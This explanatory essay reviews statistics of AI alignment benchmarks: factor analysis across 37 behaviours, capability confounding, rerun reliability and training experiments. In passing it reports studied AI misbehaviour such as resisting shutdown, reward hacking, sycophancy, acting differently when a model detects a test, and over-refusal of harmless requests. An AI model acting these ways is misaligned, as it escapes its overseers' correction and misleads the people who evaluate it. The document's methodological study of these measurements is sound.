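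The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance across the 37 behaviours, and the second for 7.8%. The paper concludes that alignment is a unified construct, much like general intelligence. It cites four findings that it says converge: the 60.2%, the average correlation of 0.54, parallel analysis, and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978, which measures how consistently a set of items ranks the rows.

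The first three findings are nearly equivalent. With 37 behaviours that all correlated at 0.54, the formula above gives an eigenvalue of 20.4, or 55% of the variance, close to the 60.2% observed. The standard formula for alpha, kr/[1 + (k − 1)r], gives 0.978 exactly. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so with 37 behaviours it would still have been 0.80 if the average correlation had been only 0.10.

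Parallel analysis is useful because it compares the table with chance. The table's first eigenvalue was 22.28, while 95% of random tables had a first eigenvalue below 5.34. That calculation assumes 24 independent models, but similarities between models from the same developer suggest they provide only as much information as 11 independent ones. Even then, unrelated behaviours would rarely produce a first eigenvalue above about 9, so chance can't explain the overall pattern.

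It is much less certain that there is only one factor. The threshold of 5.34 comes from tables of unrelated variables, but the second component should be compared with the noise that remains after the first has accounted for 60% of the variance. A rough calculation from the published loadings gives the strongest noise component an eigenvalue of about 2.5, and the second component's eigenvalue was 2.9. There may therefore be another factor, but the table doesn't establish one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also note that parallel analysis based on principal components tends to find too few factors. *Pressure Reveals Character* acknowledges that the usual checks on whether a table suits factor analysis aren't possible here, because there are more behaviours than models.

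The meaning of the general factor depends partly on which behaviours are included. The eight behaviours about manipulating users had an average loading of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for the three about robustness to attack. Several items are also near-duplicates, such as privacy and privacy protection, or long-horizon sabotage and resistance to long-horizon sabotage. Each near-duplicate shifts the first component towards itself, so a benchmark with more items on robustness and fewer on manipulation would have a somewhat different "general" factor.

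A behaviour can have a low loading because models hardly differ on it, even if it isn't separate from the rest. When scores are close together, noise makes up more of the variation and correlations are weaker. The four easiest behaviours, on which nearly every model scored well, had an average loading of 0.50, compared with 0.74 for all 37. On one of the four, evaluation awareness, every model scored between 4.4 and 5.0.

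### Which pairs go beyond the general factor

If one factor explained all the shared variation, two behaviours would correlate at the product of their loadings. Any further connection appears in the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two items after removing a third variable, c, from both:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √[(1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²)]

Here r_xy is the ordinary correlation between the two items, and r_xc and r_yc are their correlations with c. Setting c to the first component removes the general factor, and r_xc and r_yc are then the items' loadings on that component. The table shows the results for the five strongest correlations in *Pressure Reveals Character* and for the most negative one.

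| Pair | Observed r | Predicted from the loadings | Partial r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary erosion and deception | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Manipulation resistance and strategic deception | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Strategic deception and deception | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Goal stability and coercive persuasion | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Manipulation resistance and deception | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Harmful system prompts and self-preservation | -0.26 | -0.10 | -0.33 |

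Three of the five strongest correlations are almost exactly what the general factor predicts. Whatever explains the general factor is therefore enough to explain why models that resist manipulation also avoid strategic deception.

Goal stability and coercive persuasion correlate more strongly than predicted, as do boundary erosion (giving in to a series of gradually worse requests) and deception. Both partial correlations are above the 0.41 needed for significance with 24 models and one variable controlled for. But the largest correlation among 666 unrelated pairs would typically be about 0.63, so neither is strong evidence by itself. Both pairs would be worth checking in new models.

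### The self-preservation exception

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading on the general factor, at -0.11. The paper describes it as possibly "orthogonal, or even opposed" to general alignment, and suggests that it may need targeted work because training that improves other behaviours might not improve it.

The evidence for opposition is very weak. Self-preservation's most negative correlation was -0.26, which has a p-value of about 0.22 even before allowing for the search through 666 pairs. The other four the paper lists were between -0.21 and -0.26. All five use the same column of self-preservation scores, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence.

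Fisher's formula gives an interval of about -0.49 to 0.30 around the loading. Self-preservation therefore seems less connected to the general factor than most behaviours, but the data are consistent with either a weak positive connection or a negative one. An unreliable score would also give a loading near zero, however strong the true connection is, and the benchmark has only about 20 scenarios for each behaviour in that category.

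The paper also seems to read the scale backwards. Its published scoring guide includes a scenario in which a user asks whether the developers should remove a kill switch that can terminate the model. Supporting the kill switch earns a 5, and arguing against human control earns a 1, so a high score for self-preservation means the model accepts being shut down. A negative loading therefore means that models which behaved better elsewhere were, if anything, slightly less willing to accept shutdown. The paper says the opposite, that models high on the general factor "show reduced self-preserving behaviour".

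Perhaps the analysis reversed this one column, so that high scores meant more self-preservation. The paper's sentence would then be correct, but self-preservation would not be an exception. A negative loading would mean that less self-preservation goes with better behaviour in general, and every other behaviour shows the same pattern more strongly. Neither reading supports the claim that self-preservation opposes the rest of alignment.

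### Capability as a common cause

One possible source of a general alignment factor is that more capable models do better on every test, including tests of good behaviour. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) brought this concern to wide attention. The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues gave each model a capability score, using the first component of its results on 14 standard benchmarks. This component accounted for 72% of the variance among 24 base models (those not further trained as assistants) and 71% among 22 chat models. They then correlated the capability score with results on safety benchmarks, counting a correlation as positive if more capable models were safer.

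| Safety benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | 0.80 | |
| SafetyBench (safety questions) | 0.77 | |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench, direct harmful requests | 0.08 | -0.51 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | -0.86 | |

The correlations between safety scores and capability vary widely. WMDP's negative correlation is almost inevitable, since the benchmark counts knowledge useful for building weapons as unsafe and capable models know more. The HarmBench results show that training can change the relationship. More capable base models complied with more harmful requests, but among chat models there was almost no connection between capability and compliance.

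*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the work, reported that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A commenter, shash42, objected that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so the correlations might reflect the industry's history more than the benchmarks themselves. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models are in the sample, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models improve.

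Later results have been just as mixed. In the agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues, capability correlated only weakly with avoiding blackmail and with resisting jailbreaks. *Pressure Reveals Character* reports that MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy, found no correlation between honesty and capability. But the paper's own general alignment factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That is nearly as high as the correlations that worried Ren and colleagues.

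The paper says that capability explains about 52% of the variance in the general factor, based on a correlation of 0.72. But only 19 of the 24 models had a capability score, so the interval around that correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, and capability could explain anywhere from 16% to 78% of the variance.

The partial correlation formula shows what this would do to a typical pair of behaviours. Suppose capability is related to the behaviours only through the general factor. A behaviour with the average loading of 0.74 would then correlate with capability at 0.74 × 0.72, or 0.53. Removing capability from two such behaviours would lower their correlation from 0.54 to

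(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) = 0.36

Replacing 0.72 with the ends of the interval gives partial correlations of about 0.5 and 0.2. Capability therefore probably explains a good part of the general factor but not all of it. With 19 models, a pair needs a partial correlation of about 0.47 to be significant, so most pairs would no longer reach that threshold.

### Closed and open models

The gap between closed and open models may explain some of the same variation. *Pressure Reveals Character* reports average scores of 4.05 for closed models and 3.41 for open ones. The published scores give these averages only if GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is counted as closed. Moving it to the open group hardly changes the gap.

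The split between closed and open models accounts for about 47% of the variance in the models' overall scores. It accounts for less of the variance in a single behaviour, because averaging over 37 behaviours cancels much of what is specific to each one. The average of 37 standardised behaviours that correlate at 0.54 has a variance of (1 + 36 × 0.54)/37, or 0.55. If the gap between closed and open models is about the same size on every behaviour, it accounts for 47% of that variance, or 0.26. The gap would therefore produce roughly half of the typical correlation, and the average correlation within either group would be about (0.54 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26), or 0.38.

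The gap is therefore only part of the explanation. If behaviours were unrelated within each group, the split would have accounted for about 98% of the variance in overall scores. The reductions for openness and capability can't be added together, because the closed models in the table tend to be more capable. Release date probably matters less here than in Epoch AI's data, since Mistral Large 3, which ranked last of the 24 models, was one of the newest.

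Correlations that remain after these adjustments could still come from how developers train their models. *Pressure Reveals Character* suggests that training a model on one good behaviour may improve others, but acknowledges that the correlations might appear because developers apply similar training to many behaviours at once.

### What partial correlation can't remove

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* shows how to remove a common cause, using the scores of a large sample of models on 19 difficult reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when the part of each score predicted by model size was removed, and some pairs became slightly negatively correlated. Size is therefore an important common cause of those scores, although most of the correlation remained.

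The thesis also argues that including size in the model removes a misleading dominant factor. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the new model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But the new model also transformed the scores to allow for performance levelling off near the top and bottom of a test. With the transformation but without size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The apparent number of factors can therefore depend on the scale of the scores.

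Partial correlation also removes only what the control variable measures. Suppose capability is the sole reason that two behaviours correlate at 0.54. If 20% of the variance in the capability index is noise, controlling for the index leaves a partial correlation of 0.19, which an analyst might mistake for a separate connection. Model size is an even less accurate measure of capability, since training data and methods also affect capability.

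Adjusting for a test score can also create correlations. For example, cautious models might lose marks on a capability test by refusing to answer some questions, and terse models might lose marks by leaving out steps. If caution and terseness are uncorrelated, but each correlates with the score at -0.5, their partial correlation after adjusting for the score will be -0.33. This is because, among models with the same score, those that lost more marks through caution tend to have lost fewer through terseness.

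The objection from shash42 points to a further problem. If developers improved safety training during the same years in which capability rose, the two are hard to tell apart in a table of released models. Adjusting for capability would then also remove some of the effect of safety training. Doing so makes sense for testing whether a benchmark measures anything beyond capability, but not for judging how safe the models are. For a small table, it is probably best to report the correlations with and without the adjustment.

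### Three factors in 134 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a team of independent researchers and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about safety. They estimated each model's ability on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly. Its RMSEA, which measures the mismatch between the correlations a model predicts and those in the data, was 0.32, and researchers usually want it below 0.06. Three factors explained 77%:

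- Refusal strictness covers three benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, and one of harmless requests that look harmful, OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so OR-Bench-Hard correlated at about -0.7 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. It was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01).
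- Contextual harm covers AdvBench, also a set of harmful requests, and a health benchmark called Health-ORSC. It correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

It is uncertain whether there are exactly three factors. One version of parallel analysis found three and another found two. A separate analysis of about 5,000 individual questions clearly rejected a single dimension, but two dimensions were best by one of its two criteria, and each added dimension brought a smaller gain on the other. Even the three-factor model never reached a good RMSEA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' firm conclusion is that there are at least two factors.

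The factors also match the scoring methods suspiciously well. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching set phrases in the response. The two truthfulness benchmarks used other automatic scorers. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer seem to belong by subject with the other sets of harmful requests. Shared scoring errors might therefore explain part of the grouping, especially for the two smaller factors, each of which depends on one moderate correlation (0.58 and 0.52). The opposition between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is much harder to explain that way and is probably the most reliable result in the study.

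This opposition also explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. *Pressure Reveals Character* has no behaviour like OR-Bench-Hard, which marks a model down for refusing harmless requests, so a cautious model can do well on many of its 37 behaviours without being penalised for its caution. If the benchmark included several sets of harmless requests, some of its columns would probably load negatively on the general factor, which would then look less like alignment and more like caution.

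A large first factor can mean different things in the two tables. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, nearly all the correlations are positive. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the average correlation among the eight benchmarks was only 0.10 because some correlations were strongly positive and others strongly negative, so an average of safety scores hides the disagreement. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation was -0.18, but it became 0.78 when the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks measured willingness to refuse.

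The two papers seem to disagree on honesty, but their tests measure different things. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, honesty and resistance to harmful system prompts each had a loading of 0.87, which predicts a correlation of about 0.76 between them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found almost no relationship between truthfulness and refusal, and a correlation of -0.56 between TruthfulQA and AHB. A model can fail TruthfulQA because it has learned a common misconception, whereas the honesty scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* test whether a model stays candid under pressure. The samples also differ, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included many small models. *Pressure Reveals Character* used one judge for everything, which may have raised its correlations.

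Existing data could help to settle this. About 18 of the 24 models in *Pressure Reveals Character* also have complete responses on all eight benchmarks, and both teams have released their scores, so anyone could correlate the general alignment factor with OR-Bench-Hard across those models. A strongly negative correlation would suggest that the factor is largely caution, and a correlation near zero or above would count against that. With 18 models, the correlation would have to be about 0.47 in either direction to be significant, so the test would detect only a fairly strong relationship, but refusing and answering were strongly opposed in the larger sample.

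## What testing the same model again can and cannot settle

An evaluator can question the same AI models again as often as the budget allows, whereas a pollster who finds a surprising correlation between two opinions usually can't question the same people again. If a correlation in an evaluation table looks doubtful, it seems that a few more runs should settle whether it is real.

Repeated answers from a model are also cleaner evidence than repeated answers from a person. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) notes that people "cannot completely forget their previous thoughts", so a respondent who meets the same question twice may just repeat the first answer. A model has no memory of an earlier call unless someone puts it in the prompt. Contreras started a fresh conversation for every question and collected 258,097 responses this way.

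Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that repeats are no longer independent if a provider reuses stored answers or changes its service during the test. Repeats also aren't independent in chat products that remember earlier conversations. An evaluator can usually avoid these problems, but a rerun still only improves the measurement of a model already in the table, and most of the uncertainty about a correlation comes from having so few models.

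### Reliability, and what more runs can fix

For a table of models, the formula for reliability (the share of a score's variation that would recur in a second test) is:

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance between the models' long-run average scores, and σ² is the variance of one model's score from run to run. Reliability therefore depends on the models as well as the test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that use software tools, 23 times with the same setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an SD of 5.4 percentage points. With that much noise, a single run would have a reliability of 0.77 if the models' long-run scores had an SD of 10 points, and 0.46 if they had an SD of 5 points.

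Noise weakens correlations, an effect statisticians call attenuation. In the formula that Vul and colleagues applied to brain scans, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both behaviours have a single-run reliability of 0.7 and their true correlation is 0.60, the expected observed correlation is 0.60 × 0.7, or 0.42.

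Averaging several runs reduces the noise. With K runs, σ² falls to σ²/K, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of K runs = K × R / [1 + (K − 1) × R]

R is the reliability of one run. The table shows the effect on the example for 24 models, with intervals and probabilities calculated from Fisher's formula.

| Runs per model | Reliability | Expected r | 95% interval around it | Chance of p < 0.05 |
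|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.02 to 0.70 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.15 to 0.77 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.22 to 0.79 | 85% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.81 | 89% |

Testing each model ten times is well worth it here because it removes nearly all the attenuation and makes the correlation much easier to detect. But the interval is still 0.22 to 0.79, because there are only 24 models. Testing 48 models five times each would take the same number of runs and narrow the interval to about 0.32 to 0.72.

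Researchers can also correct for attenuation without more runs, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the estimated reliabilities. The correction is risky when a reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni tried it on their two measures of how hard an image is to learn, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images each. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below -1, which is impossible. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and using the upper ends of their confidence intervals to keep the correction cautious.

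The correction also widens the interval. In the example, it raises the single-run correlation from 0.42 to 0.60, but the interval becomes 0.03 to just over 1. Extra runs are better than the correction, provided they improve the less reliable of the two measures. Correcting for attenuation raised Contreras's correlation between self-described and human-rated wordiness from 0.40 to 0.71. Nearly all of that increase came from correcting for the low reliability of the human ratings, which was 0.31. The questionnaire scores were very stable between runs, so the study needed more human ratings rather than more runs of the questionnaire.

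Many recent comparisons of models still use one run per model. Harfi and colleagues sampled each of their 16 models once and checked the stability of the rankings with three runs of two models. The agent-safety audit also ran each benchmark once. *PaperCritic* (2026), which compares models that review scientific papers, reports single-run results, and its intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of 100 test papers.

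One run can be enough if the test is long. Each model in ProactBench answered at about 624 scored points, so much of the chance variation averages out within the run. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that the company Artificial Analysis ran the 30 mathematics questions of AIME25 ten times, but the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once. That seems a sensible way to divide a budget. Still, a second or third run is worth its small cost, and Zhou and colleagues recommend it because a single run can't show how much of a score's uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency.

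### Repeating questions, judges and training

Evaluators can repeat several parts of a test, and each kind of repetition removes a different error.

| What the evaluator repeats | Error that averages out | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | Chance differences between a model's answers | Effects of the questions, wording and judge |
| The prompt in other words | Quirks of one wording | Effects of the questions and judge |
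| The test with new questions | Luck in which questions suit which model | Effects of the judge and the style of the test |
| The scoring, with other judges | One judge's preferences | Mistakes that judges share |
| The training, from the same recipe | Luck in how one training run turned out | Effects of the recipe |
| The comparison, with other models | Sampling error in the correlation | Common causes, such as developers' habits |

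Zhou and colleagues measured how much the first kind of repetition is worth. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. The variance of a model's average score is

(variance between problems + variance within problems / runs) / number of problems

More runs reduce only the second term in the brackets. That term was small, because about 80% of the time a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

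Wang reached a more favourable conclusion about reruns by asking a different question from Zhou and colleagues, who wanted to know how well a model's score would predict its score on new problems. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. Hard questions are hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and run-to-run noise was usually larger than the remaining noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models typically had to differ by about 8 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. Averaging over many answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

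Wang's comparison is more relevant to a correlation across models. A question that is hard for every model lowers every score in the column by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Reruns may therefore improve an evaluation table more than the 14% figure suggests. However, some questions will still suit some models better than others, and only new questions can average that out.

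The choice of judge and wording can affect scores far more than chance variation between reruns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 responses from four models on the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences between the three LLM judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety score, while chance variation between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

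These figures don't carry over directly to correlations. A judge's overall harshness doesn't affect correlations, so part of Messing's improvement would be irrelevant. But the judges also disagreed about particular responses, and this can change which models look safest. Reruns may also become less useful as models improve. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that stronger models varied less from one answer to the next, while differences between judges remained large.

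Some settings change the result so much that averaging over them would be misleading. Li and Ni compared two small models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points lower than Llama-3.2-3B with no worked examples in the prompt, and 16.6 points higher with two. Rerunning the test with either prompt would have confirmed the ranking that prompt produced. Li and Ni recommend treating such settings as separate tests, and calling one model better only if the results agree.

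### Reruns that repeat too much or too little

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so a rerun should give the same answer and add no evidence. An analysis that counts each rerun as a new observation will therefore produce a p-value that is too small. Suppose two models disagree on 20 questions, and the first is right on 12 and the second on 8. The p-value is 0.50. If ten identical runs are counted separately, the totals become 120 and 80, and the p-value falls to 0.006.

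The same mistake is possible with correlations. A correlation of 0.30 across 24 models has a p-value of 0.15. If an analyst ran each model ten times and entered the results as 240 rows, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.000002. Contreras avoided this by weighting the runs so that each model counted once.

Temperature zero can also hide real variation. A model that is slightly more likely to refuse a request than to accept it might refuse every time at temperature zero, though it would often accept at the settings people normally use. Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points.

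A more serious problem is that the model itself may have changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, and compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another group's results from August. The model had the same name in OpenAI's API in both months. In August, it showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful ones, such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

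The comparison used only 14 starting prompts, and the two groups' methods may have differed slightly. But GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so differences in method probably don't explain such a large reversal. If a developer can replace a model without renaming it, one row of an evaluation table might combine an honesty score from August with a flattery score from October. Nobody can rerun a model once its provider withdraws it.

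Evaluators can watch for such changes by repeating a small test regularly. *GardenBench* (2026) gives models the same prompts every day for less than $50 a run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing two samples from an unchanged model to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Rerunning a test can also reproduce the same error every time. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains why this could bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. If it behaves the same way in every run, its score will be highly reliable but may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that an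 outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. Telling a model that a grader would assess its answer lowered compliance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and telling it that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Because the models were at least as cautious when told that the situation was real, this experiment doesn't show that test results overstate how safe models are in use, which is what Nayan and colleagues conclude. It does show that some models are sensitive to what they are told about the situation. In one model, calling it hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points.

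If models differ in how readily they recognise tests and in how they respond when they do, many of their scores may shift together, creating a misleading correlation. More runs of the same models would then strengthen that correlation slightly, because they would reduce the random noise that had partly hidden it.

### Stopping when a result appears

When models are easy to retest, spurious correlations are easier to find as well as to check. Suppose two behaviours are unrelated, and a researcher tests the same 24 models on both of them ten times. If each run has a reliability of 0.7, there is about a 29% chance that at least one run will give a correlation with p < 0.05. A researcher who stops at the first such run, or reports only the best one, therefore has about a 29% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Averaging all ten runs before testing brings the chance back to 5%.

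Even without deliberate selection, the first run can be misleading. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested whether a model finds more mistakes in its own work when it reviews that work in a fresh conversation. The first version of the paper stated that this method ranked first in all three runs, although the paper had tested only the first. In the corrected version, the method ranked first in that run but not in the other two.

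Stopping early is also a problem when researchers add models to a table over time. If a researcher tests for a correlation between two unrelated behaviours after 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 models, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Testing more often increases that chance. In a simulation for *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, 100 looks at the data produced false positives in 37.6% of studies.

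This can happen even when researchers aren't looking for a particular result. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how models read financial charts, notes that evaluators often stop early because the budget has run out or a provider has retired a model. Stopping for reasons unrelated to the results doesn't invalidate an ordinary p-value, but the results often influence whether someone finds more money or looks for a replacement model.

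One solution is to plan in advance when to test. For example, a researcher could test once at the halfway point with a p-value threshold of about 0.005 and once at the end with a threshold of about 0.048, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. If nobody can plan the tests in advance, e-values are an alternative. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the idea that two behaviours are unrelated. If they are unrelated, the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. A researcher can therefore check the e-value after every new model and stop when it reaches 20. This method has lower power than a test designed for a fixed number of models.

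### Confirming a correlation on new data

A researcher who finds a correlation should test it on data that played no part in finding it. It is easy to mistake reruns of the same models for new data. Contreras used the first 15 runs of each model to explore the questionnaire's structure and the other 15 to confirm it. Five groups of questions appeared in both halves with almost identical patterns. This is good evidence that the groups didn't come from run-to-run noise, but because both halves contained the same 25 models, it doesn't show that the groups would appear in other models.

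A chance correlation can easily persist when the same models are tested again. Suppose two behaviours are unrelated in models generally but happen to correlate at 0.50 in the first 15 runs of 24 models. If a single run has a reliability of 0.7, the average of 15 runs has a reliability of 0.97. The expected correlation in the next 15 runs of the same models is 0.97² × 0.50, or about 0.47. In 24 new models, the expected correlation would be zero.

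Contreras therefore repeated the analysis without each of the 17 developers in turn. At least 90% of the questions stayed in their original groups each time. The main weakness was the questions about wordiness, which formed a noticeably different group without OpenAI's four models. The second half of the runs couldn't have revealed this because it also included OpenAI's models.

New questions are a better check than new runs when the researcher chose the original questions for their results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give an example from research on emergent misalignment, where narrow training on something harmful makes a model misbehave much more widely. In Betley and colleagues' original study, the misaligned model gave bad answers 20% of the time to eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. It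 did so only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Kaplan avoided this problem after a pilot study suggested that two of seven traits were the most likely to change, by writing new questions for those two traits and reporting results only from them.

To show that a correlation holds for models in general, though, researchers need new models. They can write down which pairs of questions they expect to correlate, in which direction and by which scoring rule, and then test the next models released. If the true correlation is 0.50, they need about 29 new models for an 80% chance of confirming it. Predicting the direction allows a one-sided test, which reduces this to about 24. For a true correlation of 0.30, the numbers are 85 and 68. All of these numbers are higher if several models come from the same developer.

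Fixing a prediction in advance may also affect what gets published. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites a comparison of standard articles with Registered Reports, for which researchers fix their hypotheses and analysis before they know the results. Results supported the main hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports. The review adds that the comparison can't show how much of this gap comes from less selective publication and how much from fewer false positives. Registered Reports may also attract riskier hypotheses.

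A failed prediction on new models can be hard to interpret. The correlation may have been a fluke, or developers may have changed how they train models. But the reason hardly matters to someone who wants to use one test in place of another, because the correlation does not hold for the models they need to assess.

### Training a model to see what else changes

AI researchers can train a model to change one behaviour and then test whether its other behaviours change too, while survey researchers can rarely do anything similar with a person's beliefs. This advantage is much greater than being able to ask the same question again, because it can show what causes a change.

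Training experiments need repeating too, because training the same model twice can give different results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure computer code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned both times, and three did so only once. Schreiber and Goldstein call these three cases "inconsistent", which may be too strong, because the models trained on insecure code also scored worse in the other run, though not significantly.

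The study collected more than a million responses, but the precision of its correlations across models still depends on the number of models. Larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.89. Schreiber and Goldstein also report that models that started out better aligned worsened more (r = -0.60, p = 0.002). That p-value matches a sample of 24 data points, so the calculation probably counts the two training runs of each open model separately. With one data point for each of the 12 open models, it would be about 0.04.

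In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute studied consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers when the wording or the method of generating the answer changes. They first trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, for a total of 602 runs. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, fell in 63% of the relevant runs, and emergent misalignment fell in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% and usually increased.

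The largest changes came from a method that trains a model's internal activity to stay the same when a prompt contains a misleading cue. On average, it reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points and increased sycophancy by 19, probably because consistency training reinforces whatever a model already does consistently. Agreeing with the user is a simple, stable habit, whereas reward hacking took many different forms. Africa and Mani compared the answers that a small and a large model produced during the process, and found that the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

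The standard deviations were often larger than the average changes. Most models had five training runs for each condition, but the significance tests counted every run separately, so they overstate how well the findings would generalise to other models. The effect depended on the model, with sycophancy rising by an average of 20 points in Llama base models but hardly changing in versions already trained to follow instructions.

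The experiment shows that the same kind of training can reduce one fault and increase another. It doesn't show that making a model less prone to reward hacking makes it more sycophantic, because the two results come from different models. Some models had learned to hack rewards and others to be sycophantic, and the main analysis tested each one for the fault it had learned.

A separate test comes closer to showing a trade-off within a model. Africa and Mani also gave the models StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The average harmful-compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Many models must therefore have improved on the fault they had learned while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

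Other experiments have found that behaviours change together. Kaplan cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became misaligned on six other evaluations. Further safety training on chat conversations made it look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so the training had separated two kinds of misbehaviour that first appeared together.

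Kaplan's own experiment shows that a test's settings can determine whether a link appears. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful. Harmful advice made Llama 3.1 8B more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B, which normally reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful. But with reasoning switched off, the same trained model got steadily worse as the harmful share increased, which no number of reruns with reasoning on would have shown.

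These experiments don't contradict the positive correlations in tables such as the one in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Those correlations describe how existing models differ, not what further training would do to one of them. Suppose reward hacking and sycophancy had equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5 across released models. Training that cuts reward hacking by 20 points still might not cut sycophancy by the roughly 10 points the correlation suggests, because the effect depends on the training method. If many developers adopted a method that moved the two in opposite directions, the correlation could weaken or reverse in later models.

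An experiment to explain a correlation between two behaviours would measure both in every model, before and after training that targets only one. It would also need copies trained the same way on harmless material, because any further training can change a model's behaviour. Repeating the training several times would show whether the result was luck, and using several models from different developers would show how widely it applied. It would also be useful to change the second behaviour and measure the first, since an effect in one direction doesn't guarantee an effect in the other.
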